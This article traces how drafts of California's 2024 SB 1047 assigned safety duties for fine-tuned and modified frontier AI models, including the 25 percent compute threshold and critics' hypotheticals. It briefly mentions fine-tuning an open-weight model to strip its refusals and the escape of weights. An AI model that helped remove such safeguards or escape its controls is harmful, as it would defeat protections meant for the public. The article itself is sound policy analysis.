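# Responsibility for fine-tuned and modified AI models in California's SB 1047

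## What SB 1047 would have required, and why modified models were a problem for it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill placed duties on the developer of a very large model, so its drafters had to decide who counted as the developer when one company trained a model and somebody else altered it. They changed their answer several times between February and August.

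The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, sponsored the bill, which in Sacramento means that they backed it from outside the legislature and helped its author advance it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, also lists Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as supporters. Trade associations led the opposition, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

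### The harms the bill was meant to prevent

Wiener did not write a general AI law. The press release that announced the bill, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, named attacks on critical infrastructure, novel biological weapons and cyberattacks as the dangers, and conceded that the bill would not address all of AI's risks. The final wording, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), gathered these dangers under the term "critical harm", which covered four kinds of event that a model caused or "materially enabled":

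- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
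- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill set no number for "mass casualties", but it did exclude some harms. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model that repeated a published textbook would not have put its developer in breach. Harm also did not count if the model was only one part of larger software and had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do the damage. Finally, the harm had to trace back to the developer creating, storing, using or releasing the model. Much of the later argument depended on the inclusion of release.

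### Training, weights and operations

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called weights, so once the model is trained, anyone who has the file has the model. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights: a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data, measures how far its outputs are from what the data contain, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

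Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and the total number of arithmetic steps, called operations or FLOP, is the usual measure of how much computing power went into a model. SB 1047 applied to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer was to calculate this cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

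A data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second, the size at which the bill began to regulate computing clusters, would need nearly twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of that maximum.

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, gives Wiener's reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. He argued that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with the number of operations used in training, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, had probably used about 10^25. Safety tests suggested that those models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but showed warning signs, so he thought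 it prudent to start testing at the next order of magnitude. President Biden's executive order on AI already used the same figure for reporting to the federal government.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that the threshold equated size with risk, when a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. They also argued that any fixed number would be obsolete within a year. Wiener had tried to address the second objection in the spring drafts by also covering any model that performed about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations. The committee found that wording unclear because nobody could say which benchmarks counted. By June the drafters had dropped it and made the $100 million cost a condition instead.

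The cost condition would have exempted a model trained with 10^26 operations if computing became cheap enough to train it for less than $100 million, or less than one dollar per 10^18 operations. A state agency could have revised the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted this problem in its analysis of the bill for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and left it for future lawmakers.

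### What a developer had to do

The final text of the bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, with security that took account of sophisticated attackers. The developer would also have needed to be able to shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled, but not copies on other people's machines.

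The developer would then have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and a senior member of staff had to be responsible for carrying it out. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and give the state Attorney General the full version on request.

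A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make harmful actions traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

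The developer would then have had continuing obligations. From January 2026 it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Safety incidents would have included the theft or escape of the weights.

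The Attorney General could sue for violations. Where a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages. Any contract clause that shifted this liability to customers in return for access to the model would be void.

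(The bill also contained protection for whistleblowers, identity checks on the customers of large computing clusters, a supervisory Board of Frontier Models, and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. None of these bears much on modified models.)

These requirements were harder to apply to models that changed after their developers trained them, and the drafters knew that such changes would happen. They required the protocol to describe in detail how the developer's tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which covered almost any later change to what a model can do, including further training, connecting the model to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. They also extended the duty of reasonable care from the covered model to its "derivatives", the copies and altered versions that the bill did not treat as new models.

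### Fine-tuning and open weights

The most important of these changes is fine-tuning, which means training a model on additional data to adjust its weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. Anyone who has the weights can do this. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes so that it writes better summaries. The same procedure can teach a model to answer requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning generally takes far less computing power than the original training, because the model has already learned most of what it needs.

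How freely an outsider can modify a model depends on how the developer releases it. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions over the internet. Such a company can watch for abuse, close accounts, correct faults or withdraw the model, and if it offers fine-tuning as a service, it can refuse a job. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download. In the 2024 debate, people usually called these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact, since a company can publish the weights without publishing its training data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that open release lets independent experts examine a model, which closed release does not, but also makes abuse easier, including altering the model for bad purposes. In practice, a company also cannot recall the weights once thousands of people have copied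 them.

### One disaster, two possible developers

Suppose a company trains a covered model, tests it, teaches it to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them, trains the model further on examples of complying with such requests, and posts the new version online. Another person uses that version to attack a power grid, causing more than $500 million in damage.

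The attacker is guilty of a crime, and the company and the stranger may also be liable under ordinary law. The California Civil Code already makes people liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and SB 1047 left existing law in place. The bill only had to settle who owed the special duties of testing, safeguards, audit and reporting for the altered model, so that the Attorney General would know whom to sue if nobody carried them out.

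There is a good case for holding the company that released the model responsible. It had the money and the expertise, and its decision to publish the weights was the last point at which anyone could have prevented what followed. But it has no control over what other people do with the model afterwards. To be safe from liability, it would have to test the model against every kind of further training anyone might attempt, and the Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after extensive fine-tuning by others. The cautious choice would be to keep the weights private. The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for uses "over which they have no control", and argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. A rule that covered only the original company would also allow another firm to spend tens of millions of dollars on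 further training and end up with a far more capable model, with no duty to test it.

Holding only the stranger responsible would put the duty on the person who made the change that mattered and knows what data he used, but nobody would perform that duty if he were anonymous, abroad or penniless. The company, meanwhile, could publish a model that needed only a small modification to become dangerous and bear no responsibility for what happened after someone made it. The rule would also apply to the hospital, which would need a safety protocol and a yearly audit for a modest adjustment to a model that someone else had built, although Wiener's office had promised at the launch that the bill created "no new obligations for startups or business customers of AI products".

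Holding both responsible comes closest to how the law treats ordinary accidents, where several careless people can share the blame. It works less well for duties to prevent harm. Many people can modify an open-weight model in turn, each making a small change, and each would owe the full set of tests and reports. The company would still be responsible for changes it could not see or stop. It would probably also be the main target of any lawsuit, because only it could pay, so it would have much the same reasons to keep the weights private as if it were responsible alone.

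One solution is to make responsibility depend on how much the modifier did. Someone who makes a small adjustment is still using the company's model, but someone who retrains it on a large scale has in effect made a new one and should be responsible for it. The drafters kept revisiting where to draw that line and what units to measure it in.

### The bill's calendar

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve printed versions of SB 1047: the bill as introduced, ten amended versions, and the enrolled text, which is the final wording that goes to the governor. The Senate had to vote a second time because the Assembly passed a different text from the one the Senate had approved in May.

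| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced |
| 20 March | First amended version |
| 8 April | Second amended version |
| 16 April | Third amended version |
| 30 April | Fourth amended version |
| 16 May | Fifth amended version |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| 5 June | Sixth amended version |
| 20 June | Seventh amended version |
| 3 July | Eighth amended version |
| 19 August | Ninth amended version |
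| 22 August | Tenth amended version |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate approves the Assembly's text, 30–9 |
| 3 September | Enrolled text |
| 9 September | Legislature presents the bill to the governor |
| 29 September | Governor vetoes the bill |

The vote counts come from Bustamante (2024), *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Wiener's announcements differ by one vote. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists 49–15, and the release on the final Senate vote lists 29–9. The margins were comfortable on either count. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to rules that depended on a model's size and cost instead of the setting in which people used it.

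## February to May 2024: the original developer answered for every modified copy

The version of SB 1047 that Wiener introduced on 7 February made whoever trained a model responsible for it and for anything other people later made from it, however much they changed. The version of 16 April, which came after three rounds of amendments, kept the two definitions behind this rule word for word. The drafters first set a limit on 5 June, when they moved responsibility to the modifier for modifications that used at least a quarter of the original training compute.

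### The definitions of "derivative model" and "developer"

The draft defined a derivative model, somewhat circularly, as a model "that is a derivative of another artificial intelligence model". This included modified and unmodified copies of a model, and combinations of a model with other software. The definition excluded only "an entirely independently trained artificial intelligence model".

The definition of a derivative model covered an unmodified download, a hospital's fine-tuned model, and a chatbot that its maker had connected to a search engine. It applied regardless of who had made the copy, so a developer's own later versions seemed to count too. It also applied regardless of how much work had gone into the change. Someone who started with another developer's weights had not trained a model "entirely independently", even if they did nearly all of the training themselves.

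The draft was less clear about distillation, the common technique of training a new model on an existing model's answers. The developer need not copy any weights, but few people would call the new model's training entirely independent.

The draft defined a "developer" as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. Taken alone, those words would have covered most modifiers, since a person who retrains a model has arguably created one. But the draft excluded several groups, including end-users, the operators of computing clusters, and "an application developer using sourced models". It defined neither "application developer" nor "sourced models", so a company that built a medical product on a downloaded model could claim the exclusion no matter how much further training it had done. Someone who retrained a model and only posted the new weights would have had a harder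 time claiming to be an application developer.

### What the original developer owed for derivatives

The early drafts centred on a term that the final text dropped, "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to cause a critical harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it.

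The original developer's duties towards derivatives began before training. It had to write a safety and security protocol that gave reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability "or enable the production of a derivative model" with one, or else that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. It also could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use the hazardous capabilities of the model or a derivative to cause critical harm.

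Before releasing the model, the developer had to:

- put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from causing critical harm with the model or a derivative, and from using the model to create a derivative that someone used for that purpose;
- provide "reasonable requirements to developers of derivative models", again to prevent critical harm;
- withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it, or a derivative, to cause critical harm.

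The draft came closest to regulating modifiers in its requirements for makers of derivatives, which it left the original developer to write. A company that kept its weights private could put these requirements in its terms of service, but one that published its weights could only attach a licence, which an anonymous downloader could ignore. The draft defined open-source models as ones that people may freely modify and redistribute, but it used the term only to set up an advisory committee, not to relax any of these duties.

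None of this made the original developer automatically liable for whatever a derivative did. The Attorney General would have had to show that the company's safeguards were unreasonable, or that it had released the model despite an unreasonable risk. The draft did not settle how much additional training by others a reasonable company had to take into account.

The same gap affected the way out of these duties. A developer could avoid most of them by making a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. It had to allow for a margin of safety and for "the possibility of posttraining modifications". The draft's definition of those modifications included "initiating additional training" and set no maximum. Read literally, a developer had to rule out danger from a model that somebody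 else might train for another year. (There was a shortcut for models behind the frontier. A developer could make the determination before training if its model would do worse on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that somebody had already cleared, or than an uncovered model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities.)

If anything, the spring amendments gave the original developer more to do. By 16 April the positive safety determination had become an optional "limited duty exemption", with much the same test. The protocol now also had to explain how the developer's tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to make post-training modifications, or to create another covered model, in a way that might produce hazardous capabilities. Both before training and before release, the developer had to take any other measures reasonably necessary to prevent such capabilities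 or manage their risks.

However, the April amendments struck a sentence from the February text that made defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties. That sentence would have let the state collect the whole sum from any defendant able to pay.

### What was left for the modifier

The main duties applied only to a covered model "that is not a derivative model", or to the developer of the "nonderivative version". Someone who modified a model therefore did not have to make a safety determination, write a protocol, be able to shut the model down, test it after training, add safeguards before releasing it, or certify compliance every year.

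A few provisions did not mention the distinction. A copy of a covered model could itself be a covered model, because more than 10^26 operations had gone into its training. A modifier who counted as the copy's developer would then have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, comply with the whistleblower protections, and publish a price list if they sold access. They would also have had to periodically review the safeguards they had adopted under the bill, although it did not require them to adopt any.

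Opponents who wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee before its April hearing interpreted the bill's treatment of modified models in opposite ways. A coalition of industry associations complained that the definition of a covered model "also scopes in any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". The Chamber of Progress said the bill gave special treatment to models built on other models. It argued that this would favour the largest existing models and discourage newcomers from training their own, and that nothing in the bill's text justified the difference.

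The Chamber of Progress read the bill more accurately than the industry coalition did. The coalition was right that a fine-tuned covered model could fall within the definition, but the substantial duties did not apply to such a model. The bill did treat derivative models differently, which gave companies a reason to build on an existing model instead of training a new one. The committee's analysis set out the duties for derivatives and asked for clearer wording in several other places, but it did not mention that the bill set no limit on further training.

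### Why the drafters probably wrote it this way

The bill's sponsors probably chose this approach to leave small companies alone. If every adaptation of an existing model had counted as a new regulated model, the bill would have covered thousands of firms they had no interest in regulating.

Wiener came close to giving this reason in a reply to the Chamber of Progress and other critics that the committee printed. He said the requirements would apply only to a handful of developers training the most expensive models, and that most AI startups and all "application and use-case developers" would have "zero new duties". Encode Justice also told the committee that the bill would not burden smaller startups or the businesses and academics who use AI tools. Neither mentioned the definition of a derivative model in these statements, so the link between this policy and the bill's wording is an inference.

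In *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, a news analysis for Politico subscribers that spring, Eric He (2024) wrote that derivative models would be exempt and would probably be smaller models from startups without the large companies' capacity. He also reported that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the most input in drafting the regulations. His description fits the ordinary case well, but the draft did not require a derivative to be small or its maker to be a startup.

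### A modifier with ten times the computing power

Suppose Company A trains a model with 10^26 operations, just enough to be covered, and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and trains the model with another 10^27 operations, using its own data and methods. B has done about 91 percent of the training. Encode Justice estimated that a model at the threshold would cost $100 million or more, so at that rate B would have spent about $1 billion.

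Suppose developer B trains a copy of developer A's published model on new data until it is far more capable than the original and has little in common with it. B's version is still a derivative model because it started as a copy, so B can release it without a protocol, tests or safeguards. A is responsible for preventing critical harm from B's model, and would have had to meet that duty before publishing its own model, without knowing that B existed. A could not have tested for the effects of data it had never seen. It could only keep the weights private, or publish them and hope a court would agree that the risk had not been unreasonable.

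A might well have won that argument by pointing out that B had $1 billion to spend on training and did not need A's help, and that starting from A's weights had saved B less than a tenth of the work. But the draft contained no rule to that effect, so A would have needed a judge to agree.

The other half of the problem did more to undermine the bill's purposes. Suppose A's model was trained with only 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. If B trained it with another 10^27 operations, the result would be large enough to be a covered model, but it would still be a modified copy. On the most natural reading, B would have no substantial duties because its model was a derivative, and A would have none because its model was never covered. A company could therefore have trained the most powerful model in the world and avoided nearly every requirement by starting from a small model that was free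 to download.

The release duties fell on whoever had developed the "nonderivative version" of the covered model, which could also be read to mean A. On that reading, the maker of a small, harmless model would have owed safeguards for a giant one that it had no part in building. A commentator who posts as xlr8harder extended this reasoning to untrained weights, which are little more than random numbers, and argued that a developer might not be able to release even those, because somebody could train them into something dangerous.

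### Who noticed, and what they proposed

The first public argument about the bill and open models overlooked the original developer's responsibility for modified copies. Within days of the bill's introduction, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, claimed in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would effectively outlaw all new open-source models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied on 14 February in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. He pointed out that derivative models were "fine by default" and that almost all open-weight models were derivatives, since the purpose of open weights is to let people refine a model without starting over. This was a fair reply on behalf of modifiers, but it did not help the company that had trained the original model, and Mowshowitz did not yet mention that the bill set no limit on that company's responsibility.

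Mowshowitz recalled in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that the bill then attracted little notice for some weeks, until a burst of objections appeared on Twitter and Substack in the spring. Several identified the flaw. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, observed that someone could retrain any open model into a dangerous one, however harmless it was on release. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly wrote that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". Chamber of Progress reprinted his remark in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

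Open-source critics objected to the bill for different reasons. Jeremy Howard runs the research lab Answer.AI and co-wrote an influential early paper on fine-tuning language models. His submission to the bill's authors, Howard (2024), *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, does not mention derivative models or the lack of a limit on further training. He compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot prevent every harmful use. If the law held the makers of general-purpose tools liable, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would make them. He wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses of AI, not the development of models. A limit on further training would not have met this objection, because people can misuse a model without retraining it.

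Mowshowitz took the narrower criticism seriously. He still thought no court would hold an open-weight developer responsible in such an unreasonable way, but he now called the missing limit one of the two big problems with the bill. He thought the original developer should not have to answer for capabilities that somebody else had paid for, and that the company that paid for them should not be able to avoid responsibility by building on an older model.

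Mowshowitz proposed that a modified model should stop counting as a derivative once its modifier had used either 25 percent of the original training compute or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. All of a developer's duties would then pass from the original developer to the modifier. For an original model just over the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, the limit would be about 2.5 × 10^25. The fixed figure would matter only for originals trained with more than 4 × 10^26 operations, because a quarter of their compute would exceed the bill's threshold. He was open to other percentages and mentioned 10 and 50 as alternatives.

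Another supporter of the bill suggested a similar line, under which a model would stop being a derivative if the modifier added more than 25 percent to either the operations or the cost of training. The supporter included cost because a modifier can improve a model by buying better data. If the original cost $100 million to train, a company might spend $30 million on material written by specialists and only $2 million on computing power. That company would be above the line in cost but far below it in operations. The supporter conceded that spending might be too hard to track.

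This second proposal would also have limited the tests before release. A developer would only have to consider modifications below the 25 percent line, or perhaps a much lower one, such as 2 percent, and techniques that already existed or that researchers were likely to invent within about two years. Mowshowitz's change to the definition of a derivative would not have settled this by itself, because a company could no longer be responsible for a heavily retrained model and still have to prove in advance that heavy retraining would not make its own model dangerous.

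Critics doubted that a threshold would be enough. Nick Moran compared the rule to banning the sale of blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in one. He imagined a developer who carefully keeps all chemistry out of a model's training, and a stranger who then fine-tunes the model on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz argued that if a cheap fine-tune was enough, the model had already supplied most of what the stranger needed, and its developer should have foreseen the problem. He accepted the blank book comparison only where the extra training cost about as much as the original training.

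Charles Foster raised a harder case, in which the modifier does no training. Developer A releases a safe model, Developer B releases an unsafe one, and a third person cheaply combines the two. The draft counted combinations with other software as derivatives, so A could be responsible for the result, even if the bill limited responsibility for further training. Mowshowitz agreed that A was not at fault. He proposed changing the definition of hazardous capability, which compared the harm a model made possible with what people could do without any covered model. He wanted to compare it instead with what they could do using covered models already known to be safe. A would then not be responsible if the third person could have used another safe model just as easily.

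## 5 June 2024: responsibility moved at a quarter of the original training compute

The amendments of 5 June gave SB 1047 its first numerical limit on the original developer's responsibility. If a modifier fine-tuned a model using more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original, the result no longer counted as a derivative, and the modifier became the developer of a new model. On 20 June the drafters replaced the percentage with a fixed number of operations.

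### Why Wiener changed the definition

On 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, Wiener published *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that he had met many people from the open-source, startup and academic communities since the spring's criticism and was considering changes to the definitions of "covered model" and "derivative model". He wanted startups and academics who were not spending frontier-level sums on training to be sure they would face no new requirements.

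Wiener was more specific at a town hall on 30 May. According to Transformer's newsletter article *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, he said that a significant amount of fine-tuning by another person would end the original developer's liability, and that amendments would soon make this clear. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported the same promise on 7 June, and that Wiener admitted there was "more work to be done around open source".

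The 25 percent rule helped companies that published their weights, because it set a point at which their responsibility ended. Its benefit to startups is less clear, since earlier drafts had left modifiers with almost no duties and the new rule gave the largest modifiers a full set. Wiener still listed a fine-tuning threshold among the changes made to spare startups in his 1 July letter to two investment firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). The best argument for this description is that some startups believed any fine-tuning would bring them under the bill, as the industry coalition had claimed in April, and a threshold too high for them to reach made clear that it would not.

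None of these statements explains why the drafters chose 25 percent. Mowshowitz had proposed that figure in the spring, and his *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* also mentions a similar suggestion from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind one of the bill's sponsors. So the idea had a supporter close to the drafting, though that does not show where the number came from.

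### What the rule changed for each side

The amended bill, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), kept the broad definition of a derivative model but added an exception for models fine-tuned with "greater than 25 percent" of the operations used to train the original. Only computing power counted toward this threshold, so a modifier could spend any amount on expert-written data without exceeding it. Changes that involve no training, such as connecting the model to new tools, did not count either.

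For modifications below the limit, the original developer had much the same duties to prevent critical harm from derivatives as before. The modifier's position improved slightly because the drafters required only developers of nonderivative models to report incidents and periodically review safeguards. Earlier versions might have accidentally imposed both duties on modifiers.

Above the limit, the original developer no longer had to prevent harm from the modified model. If that model was a covered model, the modifier had the same duties as a company training one from scratch, some of which applied before training began. A modifier who planned to use 20 percent of the original compute but continued to 30 percent because the results were good would have started training a covered model without a protocol, and the bill made no exception for this case.

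The rule corrected both extreme cases that the earlier drafts had got wrong. A company that used another 10^27 operations to train somebody else's model further would have been responsible for the result, whether the original had taken 10^26 operations or only 10^24.

It was less clear whether a modifier who added a smaller amount of compute had duties, because the exception only established that the modified model was not a derivative. The model still had to be large enough to count as a covered model, and the bill did not say whether the original training counted towards the modifier's total. The natural reading is that it did, since those operations had gone into the model. If it did not, a modifier who added 30 percent to a model just over the threshold would have had no duties, and neither would the original developer for that version. The next set of amendments resolved this by naming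 fine-tuned models in the definition.

The drafters also left a mismatch in the testing rules. A developer that claimed the limited duty exemption still had to allow for any amount of additional training when it tested its model, even though it might not be responsible for a heavily retrained copy. The amendments softened this by requiring only "reasonable assurance", defined as less than full or practical certainty.

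A separate change addressed the case Charles Foster had raised, in which someone cheaply combines a safe model with an unsafe one. Combining models need not involve any training, so the 25 percent rule did not cover it. The test for a hazardous capability became whether a harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". If the culprit could have done as well with another model that qualified as safe, the developer of the safe component was not at fault. This was close to what Mowshowitz had proposed.

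### One model, two modifiers

Suppose Company A publishes the weights of a model that it trained with just over 10^26 operations at a cost of just over $100 million, which is enough for the bill to apply. The threshold for anyone who fine-tunes the model is a quarter of that compute, or about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Company C uses slightly less than this and Company D uses slightly more.

| | Company C | Company D |
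|---|---|---|
| Operations added | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Share of the original training | 24% | 26% |
| Computing cost at A's prices | $24 million | $26 million |
| Share of all training the model has had | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Status of the modified model | Derivative | New model |
| Who has the main duties | Company A | Company D |

C can release its version without a protocol, tests or safeguards. A should have taken a modification of that size into account before it published the weights. D must write a protocol before it begins, test the finished model, and keep it off the market if the risk is unreasonable, while A has no duty to prevent harm from D's model. An extra $2 million of computing power moves these responsibilities from A to the modifier. A modifier that used exactly 25 percent would be treated like C.

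In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz explained the rule by saying that if others used less than a quarter of the original compute, "you did most of the work, so you still bear the consequences". That is true of A and C, but A also did nearly 80 percent of the work on D's model. If responsibility went to whoever did most of the training, the limit would be 100 percent of the original compute. A better argument for 25 percent is that a company that can spend $25 million on computing power can afford to test what it makes, and the original developer is unlikely to be able to predict what that much training on unknown data will do.

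The limit also rose with the size of the original. For a model trained with 10^27 operations it would have been 2.5 × 10^26. A modifier could then have added 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the amount that brought a new model under the bill, and still have had almost no duties. The fixed cap in Mowshowitz's spring proposal would have prevented this, but the drafters took only the percentage. (The European Union later chose a percentage too, of one third.)

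### Telling modifiers where the limit was

The amendments required the developer of a non-exempt covered model, before releasing it in a form that people could fine-tune, to give them enough information to determine whether they had reached the 25 percent threshold. They could not calculate this without knowing the original training compute. Mowshowitz summarized the requirement as "tell us how many flops you trained on, so we can divide by four".

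The bill did not explicitly require a developer to disclose its total training compute, but disclosing the exact limit would have had nearly the same effect, because anyone could multiply it by four. A company that kept its weights private and sold fine-tuning as a service could perhaps have kept the total secret by counting each customer's operations itself and warning those who came close to the limit. A company that published its weights would have had to publish the limit too, since it would not know who would use them.

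AI companies often keep secret the amount of compute used to train a model. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had to describe GPT-4's training using leaked specifications, which it warned might not be entirely reliable. A modifier working from an outside estimate would have had the same problem. If the original training took between 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the limit is between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25, and a modifier who uses 2.5 × 10^25 cannot tell whether that is above or below it.

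The duty to share information would have prevented this for covered models, but developers of models that had an exemption or were too small for the bill had no such duty, even though the original training compute could matter for those models too. For example, an original model might be trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just short of the threshold of 10^26. If a modifier adds 2 × 10^25, the total passes the threshold, but the addition is only 22 percent of the original compute, so the result is a derivative of an uncovered model and nobody has any substantial duties. If the modifier adds 2.4 × 10^25, the addition is about 27 percent, and the modifier becomes the developer of a covered model, provided the total cost is above $100 million.

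### Models that pass through several hands

People who work with open-weight models often start from a version that somebody else has already fine-tuned. The rule compared the compute used for fine-tuning with the compute "used to train the original model", and had no provision for models modified by several people in turn.

If three volunteers fine-tuned Company A's model one after another, each adding 10^25 operations, or 10 percent of the original training compute, they would together add 30 percent, which is above the limit of a quarter. The exception described the model rather than the person who did the work, so the last version would arguably be a new model and the third volunteer its developer, although she did only a third of the fine-tuning. If each contribution counted separately, none would reach the limit, and after ten of them Company A would still be responsible for the model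 even though other people had done half of its total training.

The third volunteer might not know she had a problem. A had to disclose its own training compute, but it couldn't know how much compute the first two volunteers had used, and they had no duty to keep records or pass them on. The drafters dealt with this in August, when the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* acknowledged that an open model may have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release and explained that only people who did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves would have obligations.

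On 17 June, Howard (2024) made a similar criticism in *What policy makers need to know about AI*. He argued that because dozens or even hundreds of people and organisations may fine-tune and combine models, the bill would be easy to get around and hard for honest developers to interpret. He proposed regulating whoever runs a finished system and counting the total compute of all the models in it, including every merger and fine-tune. This would have removed the need to divide responsibility among the people who trained the parts, but it would also have freed the company that published the weights from any duty to consider what others might do with them. Imposing that duty was a large part of the bill's purpose.

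### Who thought a quarter was the right amount

Mowshowitz disliked the amendments as a whole, mainly because the new $100 million condition would exempt more models as computing became cheaper. But he called the 25 percent rule "the Big Fix" and said it was essentially what he had suggested. He admitted that some edge cases were still awkward and was open to a different percentage.

Mowshowitz did want the bill to say explicitly that fine-tuning included further pre-training. Developers usually use "pre-training" for the first and longest phase of training, on enormous amounts of general text, and "fine-tuning" for the shorter, more specialised training that follows. A company that put a published model through months of further pre-training might therefore say that it had not fine-tuned anything. Mowshowitz thought the drafters obviously meant to include this case. The bill's definition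 of fine-tuning probably did cover it, as long as the original model had finished its initial training and the data were new. A modifier who resumed training from an unfinished version, or reused the original data, would have had a better argument that this was not fine-tuning. If that argument had succeeded, the result would have remained a derivative however much training the modifier added, and the original developer would again have been responsible for it.

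Many open-source developers thought a quarter was far too high a threshold. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and startups, had objected in an open letter that companies have little or no control over what happens after someone downloads their model. According to Bloomberg Law, the coalition complained that the bill would still make companies partly responsible for whatever people created from their models. The new rule met that objection only for the very largest modifications.

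Howard gave the clearest example of how rarely fine-tuning would reach 25 percent of the original training compute. The Chinese developer of Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model, had trained it to give the official line on political subjects. When asked about detention camps in Xinjiang, it called reports of them a lie. Other developers fine-tuned it to make Dolphin, which answered the same question by describing the detention of an estimated one million or more people. Howard estimated that this fine-tuning took about 0.03 percent of the time spent training Qwen 2. If training time is a fair guide to compute, Dolphin's developers could have done 800 times as much fine-tuning and still not have reached 25 percent.

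Howard added that more than 99 percent of the computing time for a model generally goes into the base model, the general-purpose version before fine-tuning. If so, ordinary fine-tuning would almost never have moved responsibility to the modifier, even when it completely changed how the model behaved. The original developer would have been protected from responsibility for changes made by a few rivals with tens of millions of dollars to spend, but not for changes made by an anonymous person with one computer, which was what worried open-source developers.

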